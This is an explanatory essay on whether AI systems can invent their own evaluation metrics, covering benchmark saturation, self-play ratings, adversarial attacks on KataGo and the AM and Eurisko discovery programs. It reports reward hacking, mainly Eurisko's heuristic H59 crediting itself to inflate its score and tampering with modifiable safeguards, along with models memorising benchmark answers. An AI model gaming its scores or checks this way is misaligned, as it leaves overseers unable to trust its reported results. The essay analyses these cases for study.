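# Whether an AI system can invent its own evaluation metrics through conjecture and proof or self-play

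## What it means for a system to make its own test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems and track progress, and AI companies use the results to help decide whether a system is safe to release. People write nearly all of these tests and are having trouble keeping up as systems improve. A test saturates when the best systems score so close to the top that their scores no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated, with higher rates among older ones. Tests curated by experts lasted longer, but keeping the test data private did not have this effect.

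One remedy would be to let a capable system write the tests. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri et al., 2026) surveys models that generate their own training data and judge their own outputs. It treats automatic evaluation as a necessary part of any such system, because fixed benchmarks quickly become outdated and human evaluation does not scale. Existing programs already do part of this. Some rate themselves by playing against their own copies, and others pose theorems and then try to prove them. Whether this counts as inventing a metric depends on what a metric consists of.

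### The parts of a metric

A metric consists of a set of items, a rule for scoring each answer, and a rule for combining the scores into a number. An item is a single question, task or theorem. The verifier is whatever determines whether an answer is right, such as a stored answer, a program run, a proof checker or another model acting as judge. The solver is the model that attempts the items.

FrontierMath has all of these in a simple form. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, maintains this collection of several hundred hard mathematics problems, which range from undergraduate to research level. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* requires the solver to submit a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong or missing one earns 0, and the score is the share of points won.

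Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, a theoretical preprint without experiments, puts the general case in symbols. Let s(π, τ) be the score, between 0 and 1, of system π on item τ, and let μ be the distribution from which the items come. The score on the whole set B is then

S(π, B) = E[s(π, τ)], with τ drawn from μ,

or in words, the average item score, weighted by how often each kind of item turns up. The weighting is easy to overlook. Change μ and the score moves, although the system has stayed exactly as it was. The average is a choice too: for his own index of autonomy Chojecki takes a system's worst result across the test sets in a family, so that a system with 100% on nine sets and zero on the tenth gets zero where an average would give it 90%.

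An error in a test's grader needs a different repair from an error in its problem statement. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch found faults with two problems in the hardest tier in January 2026. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch could re-grade the answers it had on file. The other was misstated, and Epoch had to run the stronger models again on the corrected problem.

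A benchmark's scoring rule can also stop distinguishing between systems before its tasks do. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Hu (2026) re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks for AI agents (models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks). Most of these benchmarks score each run only as pass or fail. On ALE-Bench, the ten best systems have different contest scores but tie when scored only on whether they beat the median human. Hu proposes giving graded credit on the same tasks.

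A system could take over more or less of this work. At the least, it could write new items under a scoring rule that people have fixed, as a program does when it generates arithmetic problems for a calculator to mark. Writing the scoring rule is harder, since a mistake there spoils every item, and for many kinds of work (an essay, a piece of software that others must maintain) nobody has a rule that is both precise and right. EvalResearchBench, which asks agents to build an evaluation, is a step towards this. Deciding which ability is worth measuring is hardest. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to publish an iPhone app in Apple's store because existing coding tests left out signing the app, filling in Apple's forms and getting through review. They judged that this gap mattered from their own view of what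 software work is for, since nothing in the existing tests could have shown it.

### What a good metric has to do

A test must first be valid, meaning that its score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. Kapoor and colleagues point out that benchmarks can overstate or understate ability. An agent may do well because test questions leaked into its training data, or fail at something it can do because a CAPTCHA stopped it. A recent table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. OpenAI worried that the models had seen the older vulnerabilities in training, so it built a second set from the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. The newer cases may also be harder, and the table doesn't show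 whether they are. Astra still outscored Sol on both sets, so a test can rank systems correctly even when its scores are a poor measure of what they can do.

Reliability means that the same system gets about the same score when someone tests it again. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an earlier post on the hardest tier, reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but only four problems were common to both.

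A metric must also be able to distinguish systems whose abilities differ, and on a short test even quite large gaps can be due to chance. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the original version, while Epoch AI holds back the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 25% on the problems OpenAI could see and 55% on those it could not. If anything, cheating would produce the opposite pattern, and Epoch does not consider even this 30-point gap statistically significant.

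The remaining two standards are that a better system can still get a better score and that scores stay comparable from one year to the next. Human-made tests have recently had problems with both.

### Two tests that wore out

Epoch added Tier 4 to FrontierMath in July 2025 because models were catching up with the first three tiers. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, professors and postdoctoral researchers each spent some weeks on a small research project and reduced the result to one question that a program could mark. The tier had 50 questions. The best score at launch was about 5%, although Wolf's *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (2025) gives 6.3%, or three problems out of 48. Epoch suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

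OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the tier in September 2026, which is consistent with missing one of the current version's 41 private problems. Astra also solved the only problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated fourteen months after it opened.

Meanwhile, the test itself turned out to contain many errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The figure rose after mathematicians checked the flags, and the June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected twelve problems and removed seven. Strictly, then, the 5% and the 97.6% come from different tests. The conditions also differed, because in November 2025 Epoch had raised tenfold the amount of text a model may read and write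 while working on a problem. These differences don't explain away the rise. Even if all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer as written, the first models would still have failed on about nine in ten of the sound ones.

SWE-bench Verified measures whether models can repair real software. Each of its 500 tasks gives the solver a bug report from an open-source Python project, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. OpenAI selected the tasks in 2024 by having three engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidates. It abandoned the benchmark in February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

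The audit behind that decision covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found material faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that is not in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In other tasks, the tests check for features that are not in the task description.

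The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that a model had trouble with. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of all 500. A solver that did every repair properly and lost only those 82 tasks would score about 84%. The leading score had already risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, so there was little room left for legitimate gains. Beyond that, gains would have to come from memory. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce either the original human fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of these, its written reasoning drew on the project's release notes to guess a parameter that the tests require but the task does not mention.

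OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in its place, a test of the same kind that was already in use. In eight months, frontier scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation. AI agents did much of this second audit, which makes it directly relevant to whether systems could make tests. The agent-based review marked 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, and human engineers marked 249. The two disagreed most about tasks whose tests accept an incomplete fix. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Models are therefore already useful for finding errors in tests, but in this one comparison they were weakest at finding errors that inflate a solver's score.

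### Games and proofs as a source of items

Most methods for producing test items without a human author come from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. In self-play, the system learns from contests or exchanges with copies of itself. The simplest case is a game of Go between two copies, where the rules determine who won. In asymmetric self-play, one copy (the proposer) makes up tasks for another (the solver). The solve rate, the share of the solver's attempts that the verifier accepts, roughly indicates how hard a task is for that solver.

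A grounded reward comes from a check outside the model, such as running a program to see what it prints. A self-consistency reward is based on how often the model's own answers agree with each other. It needs no outside check, but it is less reliable because a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

Mathematics has an unusually strong outside check. A conjecture is a proposed statement that nobody has yet proved or refuted, such as the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A formal proof is an argument written in an artificial language, in which each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Lean is a proof assistant, which is software for writing such statements and proofs. A small program at its core checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails.

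A formally stated problem can be graded without an answer key. For an ordinary FrontierMath question, someone must work out the answer beforehand, and if they make a mistake, the grader will mark correct solvers wrong. With a formal statement, nobody needs to know whether it is true, because checking a proof is routine however hard the proof was to find. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, is a benchmark of this kind. Its 68 items are conjectures from the list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, of which Epoch AI counts 1,217, with 652 unsolved. A solver must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean on a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra, one of five systems tested, solved two problems, or 3%.

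A program that writes conjectures for a prover to attempt could in principle keep adding items to such a test indefinitely. Lean guarantees that the accepted proofs are correct, but not that the conjectures are hard or worth proving, since it accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 as readily as a proof of something deep. In FrontierMath Erdős, that judgment came from a person, Bloom, who runs the catalogue of Erdős problems and picked the 68 for their interest and difficulty. Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement expresses what a mathematician had in mind. And if the prover finds no proof, the conjecture may be false, unprovable in that system, or merely too hard for this prover.

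### A number to learn from and a number to report

All of these methods produce scores, but mostly for training. A training signal can measure badly and still push the system in a useful direction. For example, if a verifier gives the wrong verdict on one in five answers at random, a right answer still gets 0.8 points on average and a wrong one 0.2, so a solver trained on those points will tend towards right answers. But the same verifier is a poor evaluation, because it gives a flawless solver 80%.

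Chojecki has a general form of this. If F is the ability in question, η the size of a training step and Σ the combined noise from generating answers and from verifying them, the expected gain from one step is approximately

η|∇F|² − (η²/2) Tr(HΣ),

where ∇F is the slope of F, H describes how F curves, and Tr (the trace) adds up the effect of the noise over all directions. The gain grows with η and the damage with its square, so for small enough steps the system improves in spite of the noise. The derivation assumes, however, that the noise averages out to zero. A verifier that always errs in the same direction is another matter, because then the solver can learn the error.

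Reward hacking means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to reward. If weak tests accept half-finished repairs, training against those tests teaches a system to make half-finished repairs. Kapoor and colleagues mention models that always guess on multiple-choice medical questions, which raises their accuracy but would make them worse at supporting a doctor's decisions. Reward hacking is one example of Goodhart's law, usually shortened to the rule that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it as a means of control. Kapoor and colleagues give a reason to expect this with benchmarks in particular, which is that a task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on.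 A system that makes its own test is more exposed than most because it can easily end up training on the same number it reports.

### A model that sets itself sums

Suppose a model writes 1,000 addition problems and solves 80% of them. It trains for a week, writes 1,000 new ones, solves 95%, and reports progress. A calculator marks the answers, so the accuracy of the marking is not in doubt.

The reported scores are reliable within a given week. With 1,000 problems of the same mix, chance would move a score of 95% by about 1.5 percentage points in either direction. But the scores can't be compared over time if the mix changes. Suppose the model gets 98% of two-digit sums and 68% of six-digit sums right, both before and after a week of training. Its score would still rise from 80% to 95% if the share of two-digit sums rose from 40% to 90%, with six-digit sums making up the rest. This doesn't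 require any intent on the model's part, because a proposer that earns reward when the solver succeeds will drift towards short numbers.

The score also doesn't distinguish between models, since a much weaker model could reach 95% on problems it chose itself. This set leaves five points of room for improvement, though longer numbers would always provide more. The score's validity depends on the claim it is used to support. The score is decent evidence that the model can add the kinds of numbers it chose, weak evidence about addition in general, and almost no evidence about mathematics.

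The test becomes less reliable if the model grades its answers by how often they agree with one another instead of checking them with a calculator. A model that never carries the 1 will answer 75 to 47 + 38 every time and get a perfect score, although the correct answer is 85.

An anchor would make the claim of progress credible. An anchor is a set of trusted items or judgments, fixed from outside the loop, against which a new metric can be checked. Here it could be 1,000 sums with a set mix of lengths, which the model attempts once a week and never trains on. If its score on them rose from 80% to 95%, the model would really have improved at sums of those lengths. If the model then set itself forty-digit sums, the anchor would not cover them, and somebody would have to extend it or find another reason to trust the new items.

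## AlphaZero: rating a player against its own copies

A model that sets itself arithmetic problems can drift towards easy ones. A program that learns a game by playing itself avoids this, because the difficulty comes from its opponent, a copy that improves as the program does.

The best-known program of this kind is AlphaZero, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained one copy for chess, one for shogi (Japanese chess) and one for Go. Each copy started by playing random moves and was given only the rules of its game.

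### How the opponent keeps up

AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v. Before each move the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might go on, using p and v to decide which lines to follow, and then favours the moves it explored most. Call the resulting probabilities π. The program plays both sides like this until the game is over, and the rules settle the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

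(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises bad forecasts, the second pulls p towards the moves the search favoured, and the third, with a constant c, keeps the parameters small. Since v, p and π all come from the program, only z corrects it from outside. The updated network then plays both sides of the next games. In chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours.

In AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, a new version had to win 55% of its games against the best earlier version before replacing it as the opponent. AlphaZero dropped this test and always plays its latest version.

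None of this shows that the program plays well by anyone else's standard, since games between two players who move at random also produce winners. Silver and colleagues therefore tested it against other programs in matches of 100 games. The results are easier to interpret with the rating system that chess players use.

### From results to ratings

The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a number R. The expected score of player A against player B, counting a draw as half a win, is

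E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

If A leads by 200 points, the exponent is −0.5, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.32, and E is 1/1.32, or about 76%. The formula can also be used in reverse to calculate a lead from a match score. The last column below gives the leads calculated from AlphaZero's scores.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score | Implied lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 64% | 100 |
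| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 91% | 400 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (after 3 days' training) | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 70 |

People had built and tuned the champion programs Stockfish and Elmo by hand, so matches against them were an independent test of AlphaZero's strength. AlphaZero's leads apply to the hardware used in these matches, where it ran on four of Google's specialised chips and Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads. The check in Go was weaker because AlphaGo Zero had learned by the same kind of self-play. Such a match would not reveal a weakness that self-play leaves in every program it trains.

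The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every player's rating would not change the scores it predicts. To plot AlphaZero's progress during training, Silver and colleagues held a faster tournament between its successive versions. They added one outside program for each game and fixed its rating at the published value to anchor the scale. On this scale, AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of training.

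Suppose there were no outside program, and ten new versions in a row each scored 76% against the one before. Each lead is worth 200 rating points, so the total gain is 2,000. According to the formula, the tenth version should lose about one game in 100,000 to the original. But nobody has played that match, and the prediction can be completely wrong.

### Winning in circles

Suppose successive versions of a rock-paper-scissors player favour rock, paper and scissors in turn, starting with rock at version 0. Each version plays its favourite with probability 0.72 and otherwise picks one of the three moves at random, so it scores 76% against its predecessor. Ratings based on these scores rise by 1,800 points by version 9, although version 9 plays exactly like version 0.

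Playing every version against every other would expose this. All three styles would have the same overall score, so they would get the same rating. Because a single number per player can't describe a cycle, these ratings would predict an even match between paper and rock, when paper actually wins 76 to 24.

In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out that self-play depends on the assumption that a version that beats the last one will also beat all the earlier ones. They prove that any two-player zero-sum game splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each player has a rating f, and the result of v against w is f(v) − f(w). In the cyclic part, each player's results average zero over all possible opponents, so wins against some are offset by losses to others.

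Their simplest cyclic example is the disc game. Players are points in a disc, and v = (v₁, v₂) beats w = (w₁, w₂) by v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. The best reply to any opponent is the point on the rim a quarter-turn clockwise from it. A learner that starts on the rim and always finds the best reply to its current version wins by the largest possible margin at every step. Yet its second new version draws with the original, its third loses to the original, and its fourth is identical to the original.

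The remedy is to compare groups of players. Let A be the table of results when each member of group P plays each member of group Q. Each group picks a mix of its members, p and q, such that neither could do better by changing its mix (a Nash equilibrium). The performance of P against Q is then

v(P, Q) = pᵀAq.

If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, paper alone scores −1 against the trio of rock, paper and scissors, because the trio can play scissors every time. The pair of rock and paper scores −1/3 against the trio, and the trio scores 0 against itself. So a group scores higher on this measure when it covers more styles, and adding a second copy of paper to a group doesn't change its score.

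Balduzzi and colleagues tested training methods based on this idea on two games full of cycles. In one, Colonel Blotto, two players divide ten coins among three areas, and whoever puts more coins on an area wins it. Their best method trains each useful member of the group against the opponents it already beats or ties with, and the resulting group outperformed self-play in both games. Much of the improvement came from keeping old opponents, since self-play outputs only its last version. When the researchers kept all its versions as a group, self-play slightly outperformed two of the three population methods in Blotto. It still came last in the other game, but by a smaller margin.

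However, the measure depends on who is in the groups. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a player who seems hopelessly outclassed may belong to a cycle that is only partly represented in the group. For example, someone who had seen rock and paper but not scissors would conclude that paper is the better player.

How much this matters for real games depends on where the cycles are. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, each player first spells out an identity number in stones on its own half of the board, then reads the opponent's number and looks up in a shared table which of them is supposed to win. The table can specify any pattern of wins, including an enormous cycle, but no serious player behaves like that.

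Czarnecki and colleagues expected cycles among players who are trying to win to be common at middling strength and rare near the top, which gives the spinning top shape in their paper's title. They generated about 1,000 players per game by varying the depth and random seed of standard search programs, and found this shape in every game they tested that people actually play. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) also found it in human chess, with the most cycles between ratings of 1300 and 1700. In Czarnecki and colleagues' learning experiments, training against small groups of opponents cycled through strategies, while training against groups above a critical size nearly always led to the strongest strategy. These results suggest that cycles matter little for a very strong player. But the full space of Go strategies is far too large to sample evenly, and the Go players in these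 experiments used a 3×3 board.

### The Go champion that lost to a beginner

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested that reassurance on the full board in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, which learns by self-play in the same way as AlphaZero. The second program played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves and could query KataGo's network to predict the replies.

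The first such opponent won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to end the game too early. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained again. The second opponent gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits (search steps) per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at this setting. When KataGo used ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the opponent still won 72% of 50 games. Training the opponent took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

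By the Elo formula, a 97.3% win rate puts this attacker more than 600 points above KataGo. But there is a cycle even at the top of Go, in which human amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs and every professional. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attacker's strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

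In the games it lost, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. It had learned to make these forecasts from the results of tens of millions of self-play games, but such rings had evidently seldom mattered in those games. Forecasts learned this way are least reliable in positions that self-play does not reach.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. The retrained KataGo was safe against the original attacker, but a new attacker trained with 6% as much computing power as KataGo won 91% of games at 512 visits. It used an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones without gaining anything. The developers added those positions to the training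 too, and another attacker then used ring positions again to win 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

The second defence comes closest to a system that writes its own tests. Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, training a new attacker against the current defender and then a new defender against that attacker. By the loop's own test, the defence worked, because each defender generally beat all earlier attackers with a modest amount of search. The researchers then trained a new attacker that had never played the intermediate defenders. It used less than 5% of the final defender's computing power and won 81% of games at 512 visits. The nine rounds still helped, since the same attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. But the last attacker trained in the loop won 42% even at 65,536 visits.

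For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the network's design with a vision transformer, which takes in the whole board more easily, but an attacker won 78% of games against it. This makes self-play itself a likely cause of the weakness, since a player that only meets its own style may never learn how a different style can beat it. They do not rule out that the cause is deep learning more generally.

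A self-play rating therefore measures strength against opponents like those in the pool. It can be accurate within that range, as AlphaZero's results against Stockfish and Elmo suggest, but it reveals little about the worst case. The attackers are also evidence in favour of machine-made tests. People, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses. A learning program found them after people gave it a goal other than playing well.

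### Language models as players

Researchers now also rate language models through games. The largest recent effort is Game Arena, which Google DeepMind runs with Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) report in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* on 147,015 contests between 39 models in ten games, including chess, poker, bargaining and a team word game. They give each game equal weight and fit one rating per model. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 points and GPT-6 Luna is last with 78, a gap that gives Gemini an expected score of 88% against GPT-6 Luna.

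A ranking based on games between models can register more improvement than a list of questions can, because a better model can always beat the current leader. This doesn't hold for games with a known solution, such as checkers. Perfect play in checkers leads to a draw, so two models that play it perfectly will tie however much their other abilities differ.

Comparing ratings over time is harder. Plomecka and colleagues keep the scale steady by fixing the average rating of a set of unchanged models, but GPT-5.5's rating still fell from 311 to 284 as 16 new models joined. They had also updated the software for eight of the older models, so the new opponents may not fully explain the drop. They state that the ratings depend on which models and games are in the pool, and that a single rating assumes there are no cycles.

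The table itself gives reason to doubt that these ratings predict anything besides performance in games. Claude Opus 5.5 rates 22 points below the older Claude Opus 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol rates 62 below GPT-5.5, both gaps well outside the margin of error. It seems unlikely that the newer models are worse in general, so the ratings probably measure something narrower than general ability. Models with similar ratings can also have different strengths. In the first release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were within four points of each other, but Opus 5 won their match-ups in every board game except chess, and Sol won at poker by 118 to 82. Plomecka and colleagues also publish a profile of each model's skills, such as planning or reasoning about other minds. These profiles rest on the opinions of 15 AI researchers about which skills each game requires, so they can't show that a model that plans well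 at checkers will plan well at work.

The positive evidence comes from studies of a single game. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) had several language models play Go against each other and found that their Elo ratings correlated at 0.92 with their scores on a fixed Go test. This is a useful check on both measures, but it involves few models and doesn't cover other tasks. Results are hard to combine even within chess. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) surveyed 13 papers on language models that play chess and found that only five estimated a rating, and no two of those used the same combination of rating system, type of opponent and number of games.

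*The Token Games* (2026) comes closer to a test that the models write themselves. Models duel by setting and solving puzzles, and the paper estimates separate ratings for each model as a solver and as a proposer. Go mixes these two abilities, because a player uses the same moves to set problems for the opponent and to solve the ones the opponent sets.

### What the rules supply

The rules of a game stay the same whoever plays, and they settle who won. Scoring a game doesn't require knowing the best moves, so two programs that play far above human level can still test each other.

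Even in Go this depends on having exact rules. The first attack on KataGo worked because KataGo ended the game while a few enemy stones still stood in its territory. Human players would normally agree that such stones are dead and remove them. The computer rules KataGo had trained under count them, so it lost. Bargaining fits the scheme less well, since both sides gain from a deal and both get nothing without one. Game Arena reduces each negotiation to a win, a draw or a loss, which leaves out how much the two sides gained together.

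Most work has no such rules. If two copies of a model each write an essay and a third copy picks the better one, all three may miss the same flaws. Programs that pose their own theorems or coding tasks do have an external check on their answers, but they still need another way to raise the difficulty, because a theorem does not get harder when the prover improves.

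## From Eurisko to FERMAT: programs that judge which mathematics is interesting

Lean accepts trivial theorems as well as deep ones, so choosing which statements to prove requires a separate judgment of what is worth proving. Mathematicians usually call this a sense of what is interesting. Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to give programs this sense by having them score each concept or conjecture and work on the highest-scoring ones first. This score is itself a metric, so researchers need to check its validity as they would for any other metric.

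### AM and the concept that Lenat named

Douglas Lenat made the first well-known attempt with a program called AM. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (Lenat, 1977) describes how AM started with about a hundred sparsely described concepts from set theory and 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. The heuristics proposed small tasks, such as finding a generalisation of the prime numbers, and attached reasons to each. AM queued the tasks and worked on the most promising one first. Within an hour it had rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic, and had arrived at the theorem that a whole number factors into primes in only one way.

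Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, reconstructs how AM reached its most famous results. One heuristic makes a new concept from the overlap between two concepts when some but not all examples of one are also examples of the other. AM found that some factorisations were pairs and collected the numbers that factor this way, which gave it the primes. Another heuristic restricts an operation to an interesting special case of its inputs. AM used it to restrict addition to primes, found that the sums were the even numbers, and proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

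The second heuristic depends on AM already being able to identify interesting special cases. According to Haase, the only way AM could treat terms built from a concept as interesting was to declare the concept itself interesting.

Lenat also helped AM reach numbers. AM loosened its test for whether two lists are equal into a test for whether they have the same size. Another heuristic then made lists of the same size identical by replacing every element with the symbol T. Five Ts in a row can serve as the number five, but nothing in AM connected them with all the other lists of five things. Lenat made that connection when he named the concept "Numbers".

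Many of AM's other inventions were useless. For example, it combined the test for equality with adding an element to a set. The resulting operation checks whether x equals y and then puts the answer, true or false, into the set z.

### Worth in Eurisko

AM eventually stalled, and Lenat attributed this to its inability to extend its heuristics to the new fields it opened up. In its successor, Eurisko, heuristics are concepts like any other, so the program can write new ones and rate them. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) explains that each concept's record includes a rating called Worth, between 0 and 1000. The union of two sets, for instance, has a Worth of 650.

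Some records have two such numbers. Lenat's example is the energy gun, a weapon in Traveller, a war game whose players design fleets of spaceships. One number rates how useful energy guns are on a ship. It fell from 500 to 100 because Eurisko's simulated battles showed that enough armour makes a ship immune to them. The other rates how useful the record has been to Eurisko's own research, based on factors such as the computing time it has wasted and the good analogies it has led to. It fell from 500 to 400 after Eurisko compared the gun with other weapons and gained little from the comparison. The first number would now be called grounded, because it depends on battles fought under the game's published rules, while the second comes only from Eurisko's records of its own work.

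Lenat's paper confirms an often-told story about Eurisko that shows how such records can go wrong. H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, soon reached a worth of 999. The researchers were excited but could not see what was so good about it. By monitoring it, they found that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture with a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. They had trouble preventing this kind of trick because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguards. They eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not modify it.

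H59 was an early case of reward hacking, though nobody designed it to cheat. A program that writes many heuristics and promotes those with high scores will also promote one that tampers with the scores, if it happens to write one. Eurisko also wrote a harmless but odd heuristic for deleting all machine-written heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible, and this heuristic was one of the first it deleted.

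Eurisko's judgment of spaceships passed an outside test. Its fleet won the national Traveller tournament in 1981, and a new fleet won in 1982 under changed rules. These wins show that Eurisko was good at the game, not that it was good at naval design. For example, the rules said that a hit on the crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. After the first hit, they still had enough crew.

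Lenat also corrected the ratings himself. Each morning he went through the night's results, removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He attributed about 60% of the 1981 win to himself and 40% to Eurisko.

Eurisko had no tournament to test its work in mathematics. It began with about 200 mathematical concepts, considered another thousand in 500 hours, and rated 200 of these as interesting. Lenat writes that people later inspected the selection and confirmed it, but he gives no details and does not say whether anyone looked for good ideas among the other 800. Eleven of the 200 it selected were useful new heuristics, though none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory.

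Lenat concluded that automated discovery needs a field in which the program can run experiments, real or simulated. He also saw that a simulation limits what the program can discover. A program using a simulator built on Newton's physics may find Newton's laws, but it won't find Einstein's. At the time, he was trying to have Eurisko invent games. It would write the rules, simulate some play, and rate the game on criteria such as whether the ending is surprising. Eurisko would then have invented contests as well as competed in them, but people would still have chosen the criteria.

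### Why the programs appeared to work

Lenat attributed little of AM's success to its judgements of what is interesting. AM defined each concept by a short Lisp program that tests whether something is an example of it. The program for a set of sets checks that something is a set and that each of its elements is a set. AM could generalise the concept by replacing the word "Set" with "List" throughout, which produces a test for a list of lists, also a meaningful concept.

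In effect, AM was exploring short Lisp programs. Lisp is closely related to mathematics, so many useful mathematical concepts have short definitions in it, and a blind edit to a short definition often produces another useful concept. Lenat wrote that AM's success looks much more like a fluke when seen this way. As AM ran, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the edits stopped producing useful concepts.

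Heuristics were a harder case because many had conditions or actions more than a page long. Lenat spent years dividing them into small parts with specific purposes. Once the average part had shrunk from 60 lines to 3, Eurisko's edits began to produce useful heuristics. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown (1984) conclude more generally that the way a program represents its ideas is crucial to what it can discover. They also ask where the meaning of such a discovery lies.

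If half of all candidates are good, a program that picks at random will be right half the time, so even a poor measure of interest will seem to work. In chip design, only about one in 500 plausible candidates turned out to be interesting, so a program that picks at random will nearly always be wrong. AM worked in a field where good candidates were more common, so its successes are weak evidence that its heuristics could tell good mathematics from bad.

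A researcher could have tested whether AM's ratings mattered by scrambling them and counting how many good concepts it still found. In 1987 Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded or failed. Haase had partly rebuilt AM and Eurisko by then, but he was mainly interested in how they form concepts. He argued that a discovery program stalls when it can't use its new concepts to build further ones. The heuristic that produced AM's concept of number had this fault, and AM used it only once.

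### Keeping a conjecture because it adds something

A narrower test of interest has held up better. Graffiti and its successor TxGraffiti make conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. The user picks a quantity α, such as the size of the largest set of points with no two joined. The program then looks for a formula f such that

α(G) ≥ f(G)

for every graph G in its database. Many such formulas are true and useless. As *Automated conjecturing with TxGraffiti* (2024) explains, Graffiti therefore rejects a conjecture that adds no information to those it has already accepted. When it accepts a new one, it drops any older ones that have become redundant.

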